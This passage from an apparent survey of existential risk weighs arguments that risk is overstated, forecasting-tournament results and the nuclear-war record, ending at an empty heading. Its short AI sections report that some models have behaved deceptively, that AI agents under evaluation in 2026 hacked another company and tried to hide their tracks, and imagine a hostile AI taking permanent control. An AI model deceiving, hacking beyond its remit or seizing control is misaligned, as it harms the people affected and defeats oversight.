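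Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own DNA synthesis machines. Suppliers could check their customers, and laboratories could screen staff who handle dangerous organisms. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. For more general surveillance, he suggests a system that works only if several independent bodies give permission and that reveals only the information an official needs. Nielsen (2023) has similarly proposed aiming for surveillance that is provably beneficial.

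Defences can also replace some policing. The commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could be enough against a biological black ball.

Partial measures can achieve more together than their separate effects suggest, because the three quantities in the hazard rate multiply. In the earlier example, a world has a million potential attackers and one successful attack a year. If access controls cut the number of people with the means by a factor of 20, better screening and deterrence made each of them 20 times less likely to try, and vaccines and policing stopped 95% of attempts, the hazard would fall 8,000-fold and the chance of a safe century would rise to almost 99%. This works only if the measures don't all fail together. It also wouldn't work against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, because nobody could control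 access to the materials and no vaccine would help.

Treaties suit some technologies better than others. Nouri and Chyba, in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, explain that making nuclear material takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, so international inspectors can monitor over a thousand nuclear facilities. Biological work is harder to monitor because it needs little space, many laboratories do it for good reasons, and some bacteria can double in number in twenty minutes. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators worked on verification for ten years until the United States withdrew its support in 2001. Heavy restrictions would also hinder the use of biotechnology against infectious diseases, which were killing about 14 million people a year when Nouri and Chyba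 wrote.

Agreements of this kind depend on the great powers. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, develops Sears's approach through better relations between these states and common security, the idea that rivals can be safe only together. This would leave every state in place and so preserve the outside check on tyranny that Caplan values. But the cooperation would last only as long as the great powers wanted it.

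## The view that the risk is overstated

The case for mass surveillance or a world authority is strongest if civilization is likely to destroy itself without them. Some scholars and forecasters think this is unlikely and put existential risk far below Ord's estimate of one in six per century. If they are right, humanity could live with its technologies for a very long time without first becoming united, wise or closely policed. The table shows how much survival depends on the risk per century, assuming that risk stays constant.

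| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Time until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 69,000 years |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 6,900 years |
| 16.7% | 16% | about 1 in 83 million | 380 years |

Someone can hold this view without thinking that technology is harmless, since even 0.1% per century is about nine times the lowest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated for the risk of natural extinction. But relying on the top row takes a lot of confidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% per century, but sees a 10% chance that it is one in six and will stay there. They should put the chance of surviving 1,000 years at about 91%, nearly the same as if they were certain of a 1% risk per century.

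### Few disasters could reach everyone

A disaster that killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 80 million, about the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. To bring the number below 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million.

Humanity could recover even if most groups of survivors failed. As an invented example, suppose a disaster leaves 100 isolated communities, each with a 5% chance of lasting and eventually rebuilding. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. But their fates may not be independent. Years of darkened skies could starve every community, and if there were a 20% chance of that, the chance of recovery could not exceed 80%.

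Recovery could also be slow and still succeed. If 80 million people survived and the population grew by only 0.1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 4,600 years. The survivors would start with domesticated crops, books and the refined metal in ruined cities, none of which the first farmers had. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill expects recovery but worries that people have already burned much of the coal that is easiest to reach, which could make a second industrial revolution harder.

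These arguments are strongest for nuclear war. Ord himself puts its existential risk at about 1 in 1,000 over the coming century. He gives engineered pandemics 1 in 30, partly because a designer could try to avoid the limits of natural diseases. He gives AI 1 in 10. A hostile AI, unlike a virus, might seek out survivors on remote islands. AI could also take permanent control and end humanity's potential while leaving billions of people alive.

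AI therefore accounts for more than half of Ord's total, and nuclear war for less than a hundredth of it. Proving that humanity would recover from any nuclear war would lower his estimate only from 16.7% to about 16.6%. Anyone who thinks the true figure is 0.1% needs a reason to put the risk from AI far below Ord's estimate.

### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered such a reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly while people stayed in control. They present this as the median outcome and do not assign probabilities to the alternatives.

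The argument depends on the gap between inventing a method and using it. After researchers improve an AI model, companies have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganize their work around those products. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours because it could lose games without doing any harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads.

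Slow adoption gives people time to catch dangerous behaviour. One thought experiment imagines an AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if a robot stole paperclips from a shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions. Another concern is that an AI could behave well only until it had gained enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models have already behaved deceptively, but they treat this as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

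They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk. They mean that research might yet show its true probability to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact. No measurement could rule out nuclear war in the same way. They also think that numerical estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This objection undermines Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI, but it would equally undermine a confident estimate of 0.1%.

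Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched developers, because they think the necessary knowledge is already widespread and one flaw could affect everyone if all relied on the same few models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, for instance through better cybersecurity and screening of the materials needed for biological weapons. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. They concede that some of their proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission where human survival is concerned.

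Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that grow with adoption. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating hacked another company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. But they thought events had supported their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and are "cautiously optimistic" that methods of control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough.

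Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends this view "unless and until" something breaks the historical pattern, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have founded a research organization partly to measure progress toward that possibility. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The three researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They still expect the pace of institutional change to limit how quickly AI has effects, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence.

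*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI would not be continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects were gradual. Relying on a median outcome is also a problem, because existential risk comes mostly from less likely outcomes. Someone could think AI has a 90% chance of following the normal course, with no risk of existential catastrophe if it does and a 20% risk if it doesn't. Their overall estimate would still be 2%, twenty times the 0.1% in the table.

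### The record of earlier alarms

People have predicted technological disaster before. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), collects warnings about nuclear weapons that did not come true. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow warned that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

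Mueller also thinks people exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism. He lists about twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome to obtain a bomb and set it off. If it had an even chance at each, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, since 2^20 is roughly a million. This assumes the obstacles are independent, but a group skilled enough to acquire the uranium would probably find some of the later steps easier.

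The record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that give dates. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct warning, so the record would consist of false alarms whether the risk had been high or low. Some warnings also help prevent what they predict. Five years after Kennedy's warning, countries signed a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. People have also overlooked real dangers, as they did with CFCs.

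### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Skilled forecasters with no stake in the subject might correct specialists who exaggerate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, explained them and debated them in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

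Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that tournaments suit this subject poorly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, as the institute's research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. If the extinction risk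 continued at the same yearly rate, humanity would have a 45% chance of surviving 1,000 years by the experts' estimate and an 88% chance by the superforecasters'.

The next table breaks down the superforecasters' medians by cause and sets them beside Ord's estimates of existential risk for about a century.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord's existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
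| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 10% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters evidently thought extinction was hard to cause. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median forecast for catastrophe gives roughly one extinction for every 54 nuclear catastrophes, every 80 catastrophes caused by engineered pathogens, and every six caused by AI. Their extinction forecasts were close to Ord's estimate for nuclear war and far below his estimate for AI, although his AI figure also covers outcomes that people survive.

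There are reasons to distrust both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long been concerned about existential risk. About half the experts also dropped out, so those who stayed may not have been typical. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds and different examples. Practised forecasters are probably less suggestible, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of a very small probability.

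Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, as people may do when a forecast is too distant for them to be embarrassed if it is wrong. Surviving to 2030 would do little to show who was right, because at a steady yearly rate, the experts' 6% implies a 99.4% chance of it and the superforecasters' 1% implies 99.9%.

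### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions and found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But the median superforecaster overestimated carbon capture, expecting machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the actual figure was 0.01 million.

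Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest, so the results don't show whose long-range estimates to trust. But the errors about AI are relevant to the superforecasters' low figure. When the organizers asked them to suppose that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100.

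Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much less progress than occurred, and AI experts had also been too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel survey, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that tracks the views of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical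 work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some optimists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity.

Even the higher figure is a probability of mass death, and most such disasters might leave survivors. If one AI catastrophe in six led to extinction, as the superforecasters' medians from 2022 imply, a 10% chance of catastrophe would mean just under a 2% risk of extinction by 2100. That is much lower than Ord's estimate for AI, but if the risk continued at that rate, humanity would have only about a 78% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

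## What eight decades with nuclear weapons show about risk

People have lived with nuclear weapons for eight decades, whereas there is no long record of living with advanced AI to compare with forecasts of AI catastrophe. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This could mean that people can live safely with extremely dangerous technology, or that they have been lucky.

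The record is evidence about the risk of nuclear war, which is different from the risk of extinction. Even if the existential risk from nuclear war is as low as Ord thinks, a war that killed hundreds of millions of people could still be quite likely.

### How much 77 years of peace prove

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so by 2026 two rival powers had been nuclear-armed for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of 77 years without one would be 0.99^77, or 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 93%. Someone who began by thinking these two annual rates equally likely should now consider the lower one about twice as likely as the higher one. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are therefore only weak evidence about which rate is right, even though the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower.

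The record is stronger evidence against very high risks. At 10% a year, the chance of 77 peaceful years would have been about 1 in 3,300. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in n years, the highest yearly risk p compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and taking logarithms, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year. It falls slowly, reaching 1% only after 300 years of peace and 0.1% after 3,000.

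Turning this limit into a forecast requires an assumption about how plausible each level of risk seemed before the record began. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every yearly risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n years without nuclear war, the chance of m more years without one is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 77 and m = 100, this is 78/178, or 44%, which leaves a 56% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next century.

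Much of that 56% comes from the prior, which gives even odds that the yearly risk was above 50%, something hardly anyone would have believed. An observer who considered only yearly risks of 0.1% and 1%, and thought them equally likely at first, would now put the chance of war in the next century at 27%.

These calculations also treat the risk as constant, which it was not. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis may have carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955 (*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). Uneven risk doesn't change the limit on past risk, because that depends only on the cumulative total. But the average of the past 77 years may be a poor guide to the next 77. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) make the same point in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* about the one nuclear war so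 far, because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

### The anthropic shadow

Survivors may also have a distorted view of the past, because disasters that kill everyone leave no one to record them. In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković and colleagues called this distortion the anthropic shadow. Baum and colleagues apply the argument to nuclear war and conclude that the danger is probably higher than an estimate based on historical frequency.

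An extreme case, in which every nuclear war kills everyone on the planet, shows the effect. If 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of such a war in their first 77 years with the bomb, about 500 would still have inhabitants. Those inhabitants would estimate the risk at zero if they counted past nuclear wars, because their own planet would have had none.

But survivors can instead estimate the risk by considering how many planets of each kind would survive. Suppose 500 planets have a 1% yearly risk of a war that kills everyone, and another 500 have a risk of 0.1%. After 77 years, about 231 of the more dangerous planets and 463 of the safer ones still have inhabitants. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore conclude that the safer kind is twice as likely, which is the same answer as before. Nobody observes a failure, but survivors can take into account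 that more of the dangerous planets have failed. For this reason, some critics reject the anthropic shadow altogether.

Its defenders can answer that people should take their own existence as given and ask only what a living observer should expect to see. A living observer will see no past extinction whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but even on the defenders' view, the peaceful record would be evidence of neither safety nor danger.

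The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If half of all planets had a nuclear war, and each war reduced the number of later observers by a tenth, 47% of all observers would have a war in their past. If each war halved the number instead, the share would still be 33%. This selection effect is weaker still for a regional war or the destruction of a single city. Almost everyone would have survived such an event and could have recorded it, and none has occurred since 1945.

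### Has war itself declined?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the relatively peaceful period after 1945 the long peace. If the causes of war changed then, the absence of nuclear war might be part of a lasting trend. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this idea in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using records of wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

In Clauset's model, wars break out at random at a constant average rate and vary enormously in size, so long quiet periods sometimes happen by chance, without any change in the underlying risk. Since the Second World War, a large war has begun about every 12.8 years. Clauset extended that pattern into the future and compared it with many simulated histories from the model. The pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years before 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than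 the real one. Until then, the long peace could be an ordinary lull. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with more detail about who fights, where and why might shorten the wait.

A study can fail to detect a change that did happen. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) lists studies that used other methods and found possible turning points for wars between states in 1950 and 1965. Studies of a broader set of wars have also pointed to 1950, as well as to other dates including the 1830s, 1910 and 1994, so the date depends a good deal on the method and the data. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb are more sceptical than Clauset. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, they think the gaps between armed conflicts are so long that a few decades of relative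 peace are statistically meaningless. They also find that wars vary so much in size that past averages are a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Since the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence about the risk, many researchers have studied the occasions when war seemed close. The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and American spy planes photographed them. At first President Kennedy and nearly all his advisers favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. After about a week of secret discussion he chose a naval blockade instead and announced it on 22 October. Neither he nor his advisers knew that Soviet forces on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

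Three dangerous incidents happened on 27 October. A Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without the permission that standing orders required, killing the pilot. Kennedy had agreed four days earlier to attack the missile site if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back. Another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, while American fighters with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home. In the Atlantic, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, the B-59, to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo.

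The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Baum and colleagues explain that there are conflicting accounts of what happened on the submarine B-59. In one, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, but Savitsky never came close to firing.

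The Americans who managed the Cuban missile crisis also disagreed about how dangerous it had been. Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of one. Hellman gives less weight to the optimists because they did not know about the torpedoes or the short-range weapons on Cuba.

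### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

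Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, had no authority to start one. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide what to do, and the radars would still have shown nothing. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) compares the 1983 alarm with the three stages of the American warning system and places it at about the second. In the first stage, operators check a signal from one type of sensor. If another type confirms it, they hold a wider conference to assess the threat, which is the second stage. In the third, the alarm goes to the president, but only if that conference is confident.

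Only one false alarm is known to have reached a national leader as a possible reason to launch. This happened in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked on Russian radar like a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders decided not to respond.

### Fragility or working safeguards?

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss has come up tails, but he thinks it also matters whether the coin fell at once or teetered on its edge, as it did in 1962. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. The fatal accident began in the same way, and engineers could have recognized the danger beforehand.

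The same incidents can also support the opposite conclusion. In 1961 an American bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* quotes a declassified report which found that only a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. But the switch worked, and an explosion would have been an accident rather than an attack by another country. Historians are also divided over the wider record. Baum and colleagues contrast Lewis and others, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

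Counting near misses can't resolve this disagreement. Baum and colleagues list about 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If none of 60 did, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the average chance of war per incident at 3/60, or 5%. Sixty incidents in 77 years, at 5% each, come to 3.9% a year, the same limit the rule gives for 77 years without nuclear war, with no incidents counted. A long list may mean that the world often came close to war, or that safeguards are good at keeping incidents from leading to war. Near misses add information only if the details show how likely each one was to end in war, but for the B-59, historians disagree on whether anyone tried to fire the torpedo.

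### Estimates of the yearly risk

In 2008 Hellman estimated the risk from just one cause, a crisis over Cuba. He later explained the calculation to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. It has four steps:

1. In 50 years, three events could have started such a crisis: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is 6% a year.
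2. One of the three did start a crisis, so the chance at this step is one in three.
3. He gives a 10–50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon.
4. He gives a 10–50% chance that this use grows into a full-scale war.

Multiplying the four estimates gives an annual risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. Hellman regards this as a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war, but that holds only if his guesses for the last two steps are not too high. Using Bundy's 1% for the third step would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002%.

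Hellman now prefers a simpler argument. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years would have been below 1 in 500 (Hellman 2020, *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*). A risk of 0.1% a year seems too low to him, because the world could then probably continue as it is for about a thousand years. At the past rate of one every 66 years, that would bring about fifteen crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and he expects at least one of them to end in nuclear war. This leaves roughly 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%.

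The case against 0.1% depends on how dangerous a Cuban-style crisis is. If each crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, as Kennedy's lower figure suggests, fifteen of them would almost certainly lead to at least one war. At Bundy's 1 in 100, the chance of war across all fifteen would be only 14%. Hellman's estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who shares Kennedy's view of 1962 but unpersuasive to someone who shares Bundy's.

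Barrett and colleagues studied a narrower danger, that the United States or Russia might launch missiles because of a false alarm. Between 1977 and 1983, the American system had 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year, and none or two a year at the middle stage. The researchers combined these rates with estimates of how often crises occur, how long leaders have to decide, and how likely they are to launch. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The median estimate of the chance of such a launch was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

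The top of that range is hard to reconcile with history, since a constant risk of 7% a year would have left about a 1 in 270 chance of 77 years without nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, so they used a uniform prior. With one known case and no launch, that prior gives an average launch probability of one in three. The alarm data are also old, because the American warning command stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s.

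In 2018, Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes. They multiplied the rate of serious threats by the chance that a threat leads to a first strike, did the same for false beliefs that an attack has begun, and added the two results. They didn't calculate a total because too many of the inputs would have been guesses.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute in which 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters directly estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year at a steady rate. The middle half of the specialists' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. Since 18.5%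 corresponds to about 1% a year, roughly three-quarters of the specialists were more optimistic than Hellman. The median specialist also thought that six practical policies, including a secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk.

Long-range forecasts of this kind have no proven record of accuracy. In a 2005 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, the specialists' median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the more likely outcome even if the estimate was correct.

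The next table compares the estimates. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Source | Event | Risk per year | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | 0.3–3% | 26–95% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% | 60% |
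| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 0.24% | 22% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 0.05% | 5% |

Apart from the top of Hellman's 2020 range, every yearly figure in the table would have given at least a 45% chance of 77 years without war, so we can't tell from the historical record which is best. Estimates for a single tense year differ even more. Hellman (2022), *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares the period before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the war to playing once a year. Playing once a year with a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of about 17% a year. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, gives forecasters' estimate of a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year.

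### From nuclear war to extinction

Estimating existential risk from these figures also requires an estimate of the share of nuclear wars that would permanently end humanity's future. Hellman's 1% a year implies about one nuclear war per century on average, so Ord's existential risk of 1 in 1,000 per century would mean that about one war in 1,000 is an existential catastrophe. At the specialists' median rate, the share would be about one in 240. Someone can therefore think nuclear war is much likelier than Ord does and still agree with his estimate of existential risk. Eight decades without nuclear war provide no evidence about the share of wars that would be existential catastrophes, which depends on how much smoke a war would put into the atmosphere, how long harvests would fail, and whether the survivors could rebuild.

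## Why nuclear peace has held, and whether the reasons carry over

The length of the nuclear peace is weak evidence about how long it will last, but the reasons for it may be a better guide. If governments have avoided nuclear war for reasons that still apply, the coming decades could be as peaceful as the past ones, and the same reasons might restrain people who control other dangerous technologies. If governments were merely lucky, there is no reason to expect either outcome.

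### Fear of retaliation

The usual explanation is deterrence. A government will not attack if it expects the victim's surviving weapons to destroy its own cities. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) points out that deterrence depends on both how much damage retaliation would do and how likely the attacker thinks it is, which scholars often treat as one thing. More of one can make up for less of the other. If an attack would bring a gain of 10 and retaliation a loss of 1,000, even a 2% chance of retaliation creates an expected loss of 20, twice the gain. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz emphasized the damage and thought a small arsenal was enough. Strategists who emphasize credibility think a government must also convince its enemy that it would retaliate, even if that meant its own destruction.

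Deterrence is a good explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons could reach American cities. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) lists cases that deterrence does not explain. For about ten years after 1945, the United States had either the only nuclear weapons or far more than anyone else, yet it used none after Nagasaki. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but no nuclear ones. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also did not stop Argentina from attacking the British in the Falkland Islands in 1982, or Iraq from attacking Israel in 1991.

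Supporters of deterrence can answer some of these cases. Goddard and Larkin note that a leader might fear retaliation from the victim's nuclear-armed ally, or fear setting a precedent that others would follow. But the great powers have not fought large conventional wars against each other since the early 1950s either. Mueller, who thinks people exaggerate nuclear dangers, argues that rich countries had been growing less willing to fight major wars since 1918 and that the bomb was irrelevant. Nobody can test this by rerunning the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

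### The taboo on use

Tannenwald thinks part of the explanation is a taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and not simply the fact that nobody has done so since 1945. The belief restrains leaders, and it also led them to see nuclear bombs as unacceptable and conventional bombs as legitimate. She claims only that governments might have used nuclear weapons again without the taboo, not that it explains most of the peace.

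Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, describes how attitudes changed. During the Korean War and a 1954 crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, some senior American officials talked openly about using nuclear weapons and made plans to do so. By the Cuban missile crisis, there was little serious discussion of using them. In Tannenwald's account, President Eisenhower held back in Korea largely because he worried about public reactions at home and abroad. His motive was as much political as moral, but it depended on other people's moral disapproval.

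Survey results are mixed on whether moral norms make people less willing to support using nuclear weapons. As Goddard and Larkin report, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2013 about a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda and found little sign that moral norms held them back. Later surveys found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel, although support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the American survey with changes, they found that legal and ethical norms against attacking civilians did matter. Only a few leaders can order a launch, so historical records of what leaders said and feared are more relevant than surveys of what the public would accept.

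The war in Ukraine has tested the nuclear taboo. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024 (cited in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* suggests that such threats may be strengthening it, though they might instead make nuclear use seem more normal. The taboo could explain why Russia has not carried out any of its threats, but so could deterrence, since three of Ukraine's supporters have nuclear weapons.

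Technology could make the two explanations predict different behavior. Goddard and Larkin consider accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that might kill few civilians. Leaders who mainly wanted to avoid mass slaughter might use them, while leaders who regard every nuclear weapon as illegitimate would still refuse.

### Safeguards and luck

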